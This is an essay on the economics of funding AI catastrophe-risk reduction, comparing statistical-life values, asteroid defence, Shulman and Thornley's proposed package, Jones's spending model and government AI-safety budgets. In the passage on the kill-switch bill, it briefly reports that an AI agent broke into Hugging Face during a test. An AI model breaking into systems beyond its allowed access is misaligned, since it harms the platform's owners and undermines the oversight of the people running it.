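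Leaving out an uncertain benefit has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero, and zero is a worse estimate than a wide range. If uncertainty did justify leaving out deaths from air pollution, it would be an even better reason to leave out deaths from AI, because scientists have spent decades measuring how many people fine particles kill, while nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. The EPA's change hasn't spread to the whole government, since the Department of Transportation raised its VSL two months later.

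### Stated values and actual spending

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the most that officials think they should pay to prevent a death. The implied cost per life saved is what a programme actually spends for each death it prevents, and it can differ greatly from the VSL.

In 2024, for example, the EPA tightened the national limit on fine particles. It expected the new limit to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032, with net health benefits of up to $46 billion and up to $77 in benefits for every dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of about $600 million, or roughly $135,000 for each death prevented. The EPA was willing to pay far more than that to save a life, but cleaner air happened to be cheap.

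A low implied cost doesn't prove that a government is spending too little, because the first steps in a programme are often the cheapest and the next step might cost more than the VSL. But if a government could save more lives at $135,000 each and chose not to, it would be valuing those lives at much less than its own official figure.

The cost of saving a life varies widely between programmes. Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared hundreds of life-saving measures in 1995 and found that the cost per life-year saved differed by factors of thousands. The economist John Morrall found similarly large differences in the cost per life saved by US federal regulations. In aviation security, John Mueller and Mark Stewart found that some American measures cost far more per life saved than the value of a statistical life (VSL) and others cost less.

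These differences weaken the argument that governments should spend $14.2 million per life on AI risk because they already spend that much elsewhere. Some programmes cost that much, but many don't. The stronger argument is that a government should apply its chosen value of a life consistently. That would mean cutting programmes that cost more than the VSL per life saved and expanding those that cost less, and AI safety would have to compete with cleaner air and safer roads for the money.

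### What asteroid defence implies

Spending on asteroid defence gives a rough idea of what governments pay to prevent extinction. The economist Judith Chevalier worked out the implied cost in a response to Charles Jones's paper on AI spending (Chevalier 2025, in *Existential AI risk*). In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across, but it provided little money at first. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid in its Double Asteroid Redirection Test.

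Chevalier starts with the risk to the United States from two kinds of asteroid. One large enough to threaten civilisation hits Earth about once in 700,000 years, and one that causes mass deaths locally hits about once in 20,000. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so its chance of being hit by one of the smaller asteroids is about one in a million each year. Adding the chance of a larger asteroid hitting anywhere on Earth gives a total yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million.

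She then guesses that NASA's work has permanently halved the risk, which over ten years reduces it by 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,100 lives in expectation. She puts the total cost at a generous $3 billion, so each American life costs about $0.75 million to save. Her benchmark is $7.5 million, which is Jones's $10 million reduced to account for the ten years people would have lived before the disaster. The government therefore seems to have paid about a tenth of what its own standard would justify.

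The result depends on treating the smaller asteroids as if they would kill every American, when one that destroyed a city would kill perhaps a million people. If we count only the large asteroids, the cost per American life rises to about $1.2 million, still far below the benchmark. But NASA has tested deflection only on a smaller asteroid. If its work reduced only the risk from smaller asteroids, it would save about five American lives in expectation over ten years, at $600 million each, and the government would be spending far too much by its own standard.

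The ten-year horizon makes the cost look too high, however. If the risk really has halved permanently, the same money also protects people in later decades, apart from the cost of continuing to watch for asteroids. Counting thirty years instead of ten cuts the cost per life saved from $0.75 million to $0.25 million. The calculation also leaves out foreigners. If NASA's work halves the risk from large asteroids, and those asteroids would kill everyone, the cost over ten years is about $51,000 per life saved worldwide.

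Chevalier finds that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defence, and that estimates of the VSL are also about half as high there. Americans don't seem to oppose the spending. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60% of adults called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought that NASA shouldn't do it. To explain why spending is low, she suggests that people may see extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or may be unable to judge whether spending on very unlikely events is high enough. The second explanation fits the survey better, since few people would know that about $300 million a year is low by the standard of the VSL. Countries can also rely on each other to pay for protection that covers everyone.

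### Whether the value applies to extinction

Applying the value of a statistical life (VSL) to AI risk means multiplying a value measured for risks of around 1 in 10,000 by much larger risks. At a VSL of $14.2 million, a person should pay $1,420 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, and $142,000 to remove a risk of 1%. The second amount is more than the average American's annual income, although people could spread the payment over many years. Jones (2025) makes the same comparison in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, using a VSL of $10 million. To remove a 16% risk, people would have to give up everything they expected to consume in the next 40 years.

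People wouldn't pay that much, because each dollar matters more to them as they get poorer. Suppose someone expects to consume $56,000 a year for 40 years, or $2.24 million in total, and an extra dollar is worth four times as much to them if they have half as much money. That is the rate Jones assumes in his model. The most they would pay to remove a risk of *p* is 14.2*p*/(1 + 6.34*p*) million dollars.

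| Risk removed | VSL multiplied by the risk | Most the person would pay | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,420 | $1,419 | $14.2 million |
| 1% | $142,000 | $134,000 | $13.4 million |
| 10% | $1.42 million | $870,000 | $8.7 million |
| 50% | $7.1 million | $1.7 million | $3.4 million |

The value of a statistical life (VSL) overstates what people would pay for large cuts in risk, but the error is small for the cuts that governments are likely to fund. Shulman and Thornley's package of measures would cut the risk by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, and for cuts of that size the VSL overstates what people would pay by about 3% at most. The error becomes serious only for policies that would remove a risk of several percentage points.

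Adding up the amounts people would pay to remove individual dangers can also seriously overstate what they would pay to remove them all. In this model, someone who would pay $870,000 to remove one 10% risk would pay about $1.6 million to remove five of them. Paying five times as much would take almost twice their lifetime consumption. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck similarly argued that a society shouldn't necessarily prevent every catastrophe, even if preventing each one would be worthwhile by itself. A government that applies the VSL to AI, pandemics and nuclear war should therefore consider them together.

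Another difficulty is that the VSL is estimated from risks that strike people separately. When 10,000 workers each accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, about one of them dies, whereas an extinction kills everyone at once. People care about what happens to others, so this difference could matter to them. It shouldn't change what they would pay purely to protect themselves, since a 1% chance of death takes the same expected years of life from them whether or not their neighbours die too.

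People's concern for what happens after they die could make extinction either worse or less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. A parent may pay for a safer car partly so that her children won't grow up without her. If the children would die too, that reason disappears, and nobody is left to grieve. But many people want their families, countries and life's work to outlast them, and extinction would destroy all of these. This is a loss to people alive today, even if future generations don't matter in themselves. Wage studies can't measure it, because workers who accept a risk of dying on the job expect the rest of the world to survive them.

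Not all philosophers think extinction is bad, and Chevalier cites Torbjörn Tännsjö's 2023 chapter *Does It Matter if We Go Extinct?* as evidence. Like the person-affecting view, doubt about whether extinction is bad concerns the value of having future generations more than the value of living people's lives.

The case for funding AI safety doesn't depend on putting an exact value on the deaths. If extinction were only a tenth as bad as the VSL suggests, the $10 billion project would break even at a probability of about 1 in 12,000 instead of 1 in 116,000. At the $0.75 million a life that Chevalier calculated for asteroids, the threshold would be about 1 in 6,000. Even the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person study gave a probability of 0.12%, about seven times that threshold. But these thresholds are based on the lives of everyone in the world. If the American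 government counted only Americans and valued their lives at $0.75 million, the probability would have to be about 0.4%.

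## A government that counts only its own citizens

Governments spend most of their citizens' taxes on their citizens. If the American government ignored deaths abroad, the number of lives it counted as saved by preventing extinction would fall from 8.2 billion to about 340 million, and the cost per life counted would be about 24 times as high. Shulman and Thornley argue, using mostly cautious inputs, that the United States should still spend far more on preventing catastrophes.

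### From Ord's estimates to a benefit in dollars

The calculation starts with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% a decade. Shulman and Thornley expect the world population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people would give each person at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. After allowing for people who will die of something else first, an American's risk over the decade is about 1%, which they estimate is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

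They then propose a package of measures and add up its cost over ten years.

| Measure | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness in President Biden's 2023 budget, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
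| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They round this up to $400 billion and assume that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in five steps:

1. A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 5/9 of that, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
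3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays all the costs now and the benefits come only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% reduces that to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who were alive in 2025, which makes their share $517 billion.

The benefit is therefore 1.6 times the cost for all Americans and 1.3 times for those alive in 2025. Shulman and Thornley prefer a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, which give a benefit of $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by 5, the higher value per life by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by 1.5.

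The package does less well by health systems' standards. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At the older American limit of $50,000, the cut is worth half as much, so the package as a whole costs more than it is worth, although Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its measures would still be worth their cost. They also leave out some benefits, such as preventing disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people.

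### The assumed cut in risk

The weakest step is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025, differing only in the things we are uncertain about. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this a low bar. Imagining the worlds makes the claim easier to grasp but gives no evidence for it.

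Ord's estimates imply a 1.85% risk of catastrophe this decade, or 18 or 19 catastrophes in every 1,000 worlds. To reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the package has to prevent about one in 18 of them. The preferred figure of 0.5 points means preventing five, more than a quarter. If the real risk were a tenth of Ord's, fewer than two worlds in 1,000 would suffer a catastrophe, and a 0.1-point reduction would be a remarkable success because it would prevent more than half of them. So although the 1.85% doesn't appear in any of the five steps, the 0.1 points is plausible only if the risk is roughly that large.

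The cautious inputs also leave little room for error. The package breaks even at a cut of 0.062 points, or 0.077 if only Americans alive in 2025 count, so its costs would exceed its benefits if the true effect were 0.05 points. Valuing a life at $11.8 million and using a 3% discount rate lowers the break-even point to 0.025 points, which leaves more room for error.

Timing matters too, because the sum counts only catastrophes that happen within ten years. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away, though they expect people to be better prepared by then. Ord's 10% for AI comes from a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the December 2024 survey. If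 they are right, spreading the AI risk evenly over the century puts too little of it in the next few decades.

The case for most of the package doesn't depend on any of these estimates. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, according to a figure Shulman and Thornley cite, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year, so they pay for themselves if they achieve that reduction, even if no pandemic ever kills billions. No AI accident has yet cost the country anything comparable, so the same argument doesn't work for AI spending.

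### AI on its own

AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, about 3% of the itemised cost. On the same cautious inputs, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so spending $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. For Americans alive in 2025, the break-even cut is 0.0019 percentage points.

Cutting the risk by 0.0015 percentage points means preventing one catastrophe in about 65,000 worlds. On Ord's estimate of 10% for the century, AI would cause a catastrophe this decade in about 680 of those worlds, and the programme would have to prevent one of them. If the risk is much lower, the programme would have to prevent a larger share. If the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is spread evenly over the period, AI would cause a catastrophe this decade in about 30 of the 65,000 worlds. On the 0.12% given by the sceptical group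 in the 22-person study, it would do so in about 10.

Preventing one catastrophe in ten is a lot to expect from $10 billion, so a sceptic could reasonably reject the programme on these inputs. With the current value of $14.2 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the programme would need to prevent only about one in 30. People who accept the sceptics' probability can therefore disagree about the spending, depending on how much they think research and regulation can achieve.

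On the cautious inputs, the American government would break even by paying about $65 billion for each 0.01-point cut in risk. That is far above the $100 million to $1 billion that Linch would pay, and about three times the $20 billion in Cotra's conservative estimate for pandemic work. Lewis's assumption implied $100 billion, which is too expensive on the cautious inputs but worth paying at $14.2 million a life and 3%. These three prices are judgements rather than measurements, but the spending would still be justified on the cautious inputs if the true price were 60 times the top of Linch's range.

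The $10 billion is a round upper limit and isn't based on a list of projects. Shulman and Thornley would spend it on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend; research into how neural networks work internally; and the design of rules and institutions.

### Smaller and poorer countries

The same calculation works for any country, using its own population and value of a life. The break-even cut in risk is the cost times 1.97 (ten years of discounting at 7%), divided by the product of 5/9 of the population and the value of a life.

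Britain has about 69 million people. NICE's limits for the health service come to about £1 million a life, or $1.34 million at the exchange rate in Hurriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. These limits don't measure what people would pay for their own safety, and Shulman and Thornley think that NICE's range has little principled basis. Chevalier notes that European estimates of the value of a statistical life are about half the American ones, so the cautious American figure of $7 million becomes $3.5 million for Britain. The table uses both the $1.34 million and $3.5 million figures for Britain and adds two invented countries.

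| Country | Population | Value of a life | Cut in risk at which $10 billion breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, current value | 330 million | $14.2 million | 0.0008 points |
| United States, cautious value | 330 million | $7 million | 0.0015 points |
| Britain, half the cautious American value | 69 million | $3.5 million | 0.015 points |
| Britain, NICE | 69 million | $1.34 million | 0.038 points |
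| Invented poor country | 69 million | $350,000 | 0.15 points |
| Invented small country | 5 million | $3.5 million | 0.2 points |

On the cautious value, Britain needs a cut in risk 10 to 25 times as large as the United States does. The small country would need to remove about a fifth of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies for the decade, which no country of 5 million people could expect to do alone. People with higher incomes pay more for safety, so the population multiplied by the value of a life roughly follows the size of a country's economy. A large poor country and a small rich one can therefore have equally weak reasons to act alone.

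On cautious inputs, the full $400 billion package would cost Britain more than its citizens would gain, because cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth only $26 billion to $68 billion to them. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, then with half of the $11.8 million value and a 3% discount rate, the benefit to Britons is about $840 billion, and Britain would gain even if it paid for the whole package. The case for a medium-sized country therefore depends much more on the assumed effect than the American case does.

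### Free-riding and racing

A seat belt protects the person who buys the car, and a government that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. But if AI safety research prevents an extinction, it protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Chevalier calls spending on this research "not fully appropriable" by the nation that makes it, and doubts that what a government pays for ordinary safety shows what it will pay for AI safety.

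The American spending still makes sense, because the $646 billion excludes foreign lives and the benefit to Americans is the same whether or not other countries pay. But each country stops spending too early. The United States has about a quarter of the world's income. If people everywhere value safety in proportion to their incomes, an American government acting alone would stop when another dollar bought one dollar's worth of safety for Americans, even though it would buy about four dollars' worth for the world. Britain, with about 3% of world income, would stop when another dollar still bought more than thirty dollars' worth for the world. Smaller countries have even less reason to start spending.

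American spending could also lead other governments to spend less, which would shrink the net reduction in risk. But for now they spend so little that they have hardly anything to cut.

Chevalier raises a more serious problem for limits on AI development. If the United States slows its own companies, other countries may race ahead, especially those for which the immediate income matters most. Suppose a limit removes 0.05 points of risk from American systems but moves enough work abroad to add 0.04 points. Americans then bear the whole cost of the limit and get only a fifth of the expected reduction in risk. If the work abroad is less careful, total risk could rise. A government considering a pause or a strict limit therefore has to forecast what rivals will do, which it can mostly skip when considering safety research.

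Countries can share the costs. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On cautious assumptions, this is too expensive for the United States alone, which would gain $646 billion. The European Union has about 450 million people, and if their lives are valued at half the American figure, it would gain about $445 billion. Together they would gain $1.09 trillion, so if each paid in proportion to its benefit, both would come out slightly ahead. Either would do better if the other paid, but each would know that the measure fails if it refuses, which makes it harder to leave the cost to the other.

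Governments have cooperated like this on a small scale. The European Space Agency launched its Hera mission to study the asteroid that NASA had hit, and NASA appointed scientists to take part. Chevalier considers cooperation on AI much less developed and more controversial. Still, the British and American institutes that test AI models have agreed to share research and testing, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

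The United States also controls more of the risk than its share of the world's population suggests, because the leading AI companies are American. Transformer reports that in 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Few other governments could have done either. In July, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced a bill that would go further. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

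The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill has a gap, because it covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, and this breach began during a test of an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in committee.

Such powers cost taxpayers little, although a cost-benefit analysis must also include losses to companies and their customers. They make reducing the risk cheaper for the United States than for a country without leading laboratories. They don't solve the problem of racing, because a government can shut down only the companies within its reach, and costly enough restrictions could persuade some of them to leave.

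A country that doesn't control the leading AI companies can still influence them. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute found. Britain's work is hard to explain if governments only free-ride, because Britain spends more than the United States even though it gains much less from a given cut in risk.

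### What governments spend now

In DSIT (2025), Britain's science department planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years, enough to maintain its current operations. The £60 million is about 0.4% of the department's annual research budget over those four years. In its October 2026 budget, the government promised the institute another £120 million and put £165 million into using AI against biological threats and preparing treatments for dangerous pathogens (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The £120 million equals two years of the institute's planned funding, but the Treasury did not say what period it covers. The budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026).

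The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts that amount at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Britain spends about 40 times as much per person.

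Congress may raise the American figure. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the centre needed closer to $100 million, though he had withdrawn an amendment to that effect because nobody yet knew exactly what it would need. By November, House Republicans hoped to pass a bill with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 before Democrats take control of the House in January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

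The table applies the cautious American inputs to these budgets and both British values of a life to the institute. It treats ten years of spending as if the government paid it all at the start.

| Budget | Yearly spending | Cut in risk at which ten years of spending breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| American centre now | $10 million | 0.000015 points |
| American centre under the proposed bill | $100 million | 0.00015 points |
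| Shulman and Thornley's AI programme | up to $1 billion | 0.0015 points |
| British institute, planned budget | £60 million (about $80 million) | 0.0012 to 0.003 points |

The American centre would justify its current budget to Americans if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 6.5 million. A budget a hundred times larger would still need to lower it only slightly. Shulman and Thornley estimated that the world spent less than $100 million a year on reducing the risk of AI catastrophe. The British institute alone now has almost that much, although it also studies smaller dangers. NASA's planetary defence budget is about $300 million, 30 times the centre's. Chevalier observed in 2025 that Congress and the president were maintaining planetary defence funding while cutting spending on AI risk.

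Politicians have weak incentives to correct this even where the country would gain. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people would benefit from a safer world, but it is in few people's interest to work for one, because whoever does the work bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. Few voters know enough about the risk to reward a politician who reduces it.

Money may not be the main constraint on the American centre, either. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that it could use more resources, partly because the experts it needs can earn far more in private companies. But Transformer reports that the centre played only a marginal part in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, and that no federal agency or AI company is legally required to listen to it. The White House removed a new director after four days in April, and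 in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In November it still had no permanent leader, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but it works closely with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings inform other regulators' work. A tenfold increase in the American budget would pay for more tests, but they would reduce the risk only if someone with the power to stop a release acted on the results.

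## How much of national income a selfish society should spend

The break-even figures above show whether a programme of a given size is worth its cost. In a 2025 paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large the programme should be if people care only about their own lives. In most of the cases he tried, the answer was at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly income). Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, about 300 times what Shulman and Thornley would spend on AI. But Jones's equations seem to understate the cost of the spending tenfold, and his result also depends heavily on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

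### A year's income and the Covid comparison

Jones starts from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's income. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading that amount over the period comes to $5,000 a year, or 5 to 6% of income.

Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back their activity to avoid the disease, and the country lost nearly 4% of its GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. In an earlier paper, Jones and two colleagues calculated that Americans would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a 0.44% mortality rate.

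Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and we can learn little about the price of safety from the comparison. Covid killed 1.3 million Americans despite the lost output, so the 4% prevented some unknown number of further deaths. People who stayed at home also lowered their own risk immediately, while AI safety research protects people whether or not they pay for it. On the other hand, Covid killed mostly old people, and the average victim of an AI catastrophe would lose more years of life.

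### The model

One person stands for everyone in Jones's model. For ten years she divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of that period AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and if she survives she consumes all her income from then on. She chooses her spending *x* to maximise

u(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*

Here *y* is her income, u is the well-being she gets from consumption, δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction after she has spent *x*, *V* is the value of the rest of her life, and β discounts that value because it comes later. Nobody unborn appears in the formula. She should keep spending until the last dollar costs her as much in lost consumption as it gains her in survival. If *s* is the share of income she spends, this gives the rule

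*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 per person a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which Jones considers low, the rule gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of national income.

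This is only a rough guide, because effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises. Jones therefore specifies how the risk falls. If society spends *k* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

*r* × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × (1 − *e*)^*k*]

where *r* is the risk without any spending, *f* is the share of it that money could ever remove, and *e* is the share of that removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate. In his baseline, one year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second year's cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount brings it below 0.5%.

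| Quantity | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending (*r*) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money could ever remove (*f*) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates (*e*) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones also discounts the future at 1% a year and, as in the earlier calculation of what people would pay to avoid large risks, assumes a dollar is worth more to people as they get poorer.

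### What Jones found

The best spending at the baseline is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
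| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best amount to spend, because less money achieves the same reduction in risk. This is why the figure falls from 15.8% to 12.5% when spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk.

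Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%. In each run, though, the society knows exactly how large the risk is and how effectively spending reduces it. A real society knows neither, so it has to choose the single amount that does best on average across all the cases, and that amount could be higher or lower than 8.1%.

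The best amount is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's approximate condition for this is

*e* × years until the danger × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is what people would give to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, a 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40 by the time the danger comes, so her life is worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Removing half of a 1% risk is therefore worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. With a risk of 0.1%, willingness to pay falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, so she should spend nothing. She should also spend nothing if money could remove only a tenth of the 1% risk, since the product is then 0.6.

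### Ten years of spending at the cost of one

Spending 15.8% of income is too much by Jones's own figures. Over ten years, it adds up to 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 a person at $56,000 a year. The spending cuts the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth at most $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The person in the model therefore pays nearly three times what the safety is worth to her.

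The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. She gives up consumption for ten years, so her life should be worth 18 ten-year blocks of consumption, but the model uses 180, its worth in single years. This makes safety look ten times as valuable as it is. Removing the factor of 10 for the years from the zero-spending condition lowers the baseline product from 3 to 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero.

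Correcting the mismatch has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The table shows the solutions to Jones's equation with and without the correction, using his other baseline values.

| Risk of extinction in ten years | Best yearly spending, Jones's equation | Best yearly spending, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

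After the correction, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%, and in most of the 10 million runs the best level of spending would be zero. The AI researchers' median estimates of 5% and 10% are above that threshold, but they set no time limit and include disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, even if AI progress is rapid. Counting one future generation, as Jones does in his last variation, triples the stakes and raises the best level of spending at a 1% risk back to about 2.7% of GDP.

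The same correction applies to the rough rule, because its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 a person for the whole decade. Across 340 million Americans, that is $34 billion a year, or about 0.1% of GDP. This is much less than Jones's figure, but still more than 30 times the cost of Shulman and Thornley's AI programme.

In the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, but he refers to risks over the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade, as in the draft. In the Stanford interview, he again reports an average slightly above 8% of GDP, with no spending justified in about a third of the runs.

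### A planner who would give up most of consumption

Other economists have reached even larger figures. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, revised April 2026) considers a planner who can pay to make advanced AI completely safe. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of everyone's consumption every year, forever. If the chance of immediate extinction is 1%, with another 1% chance 50 years later, the planner would still give up at least 10%.

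These figures are upper limits on useful spending. Growiec and Prettner estimate what complete safety is worth, but not how much of it money can buy, so a government can't use the figures to set a budget. The planner in their model also counts well-being into the indefinite future, at a discount, so it is not selfish in the way the person in Jones's model is.

Two further assumptions push the 87.5% up. The first is that safe AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year. The second is implicit in the paper's scale for well-being, which makes a year of life worth almost 11 years of consumption. Jones's $10 million, spread over 40 years, makes it worth about 4.5. With Jones's value in the paper's formula, the planner would give up about 77%, and with growth of 1.75%, the rate the paper assumes without an AI takeover, about 40%. That is still a very large share of income to spend on removing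 a 10% risk, but it is less than half of the 87.5%.

### How much safety the money buys

The slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a talk Jones gave in October 2025, note that the simple VSL argument ignores the effectiveness of mitigation, though he considers the intuition correct. The model includes effectiveness, but there was no evidence for what values to use. Jones assumed that money can remove 50% of the risk and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate 50% of that removable part, then tried wide ranges around both figures. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about the paper ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), asked how much risk reduction he had assumed per dollar.

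Jones's baseline assumes that the first 0.01-point cut in risk costs Americans about $550 billion, far more than the prices from Linch, Cotra and Lewis. The next table shows how the best amount to spend changes with this price. It keeps his assumption of a 1% risk over ten years, half of which money can remove. It values each American life at $6.8 million, which is his $10 million adjusted for the ten years already lived and the discount. As in his model, each further dollar removes a little less risk than the one before.

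| Price of the first 0.01-point cut | Source of the price | Best yearly spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Bottom of Linch's range | $4 billion | 0.01% |
| $1 billion | Top of Linch's range | $27 billion | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | Cotra | $240 billion | 0.8% |
| $100 billion | Lewis | $400 billion | 1.3% |
| $550 billion | Jones's baseline | Nothing | 0 |

The best budget rises with the price of safety, then drops to zero at a price of about $230 billion, where even the first cut in risk costs more than the American lives it saves are worth. Jones's 1% of GDP is therefore about right if safety is as expensive as Cotra or Lewis assumed, but a small fraction of 1% is enough if it is as cheap as Linch hoped. Even the lowest positive budget, $4 billion, is far above what the world spends on safety. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted *New York Times* column, cites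 an estimate of just over $100 million for 2024.

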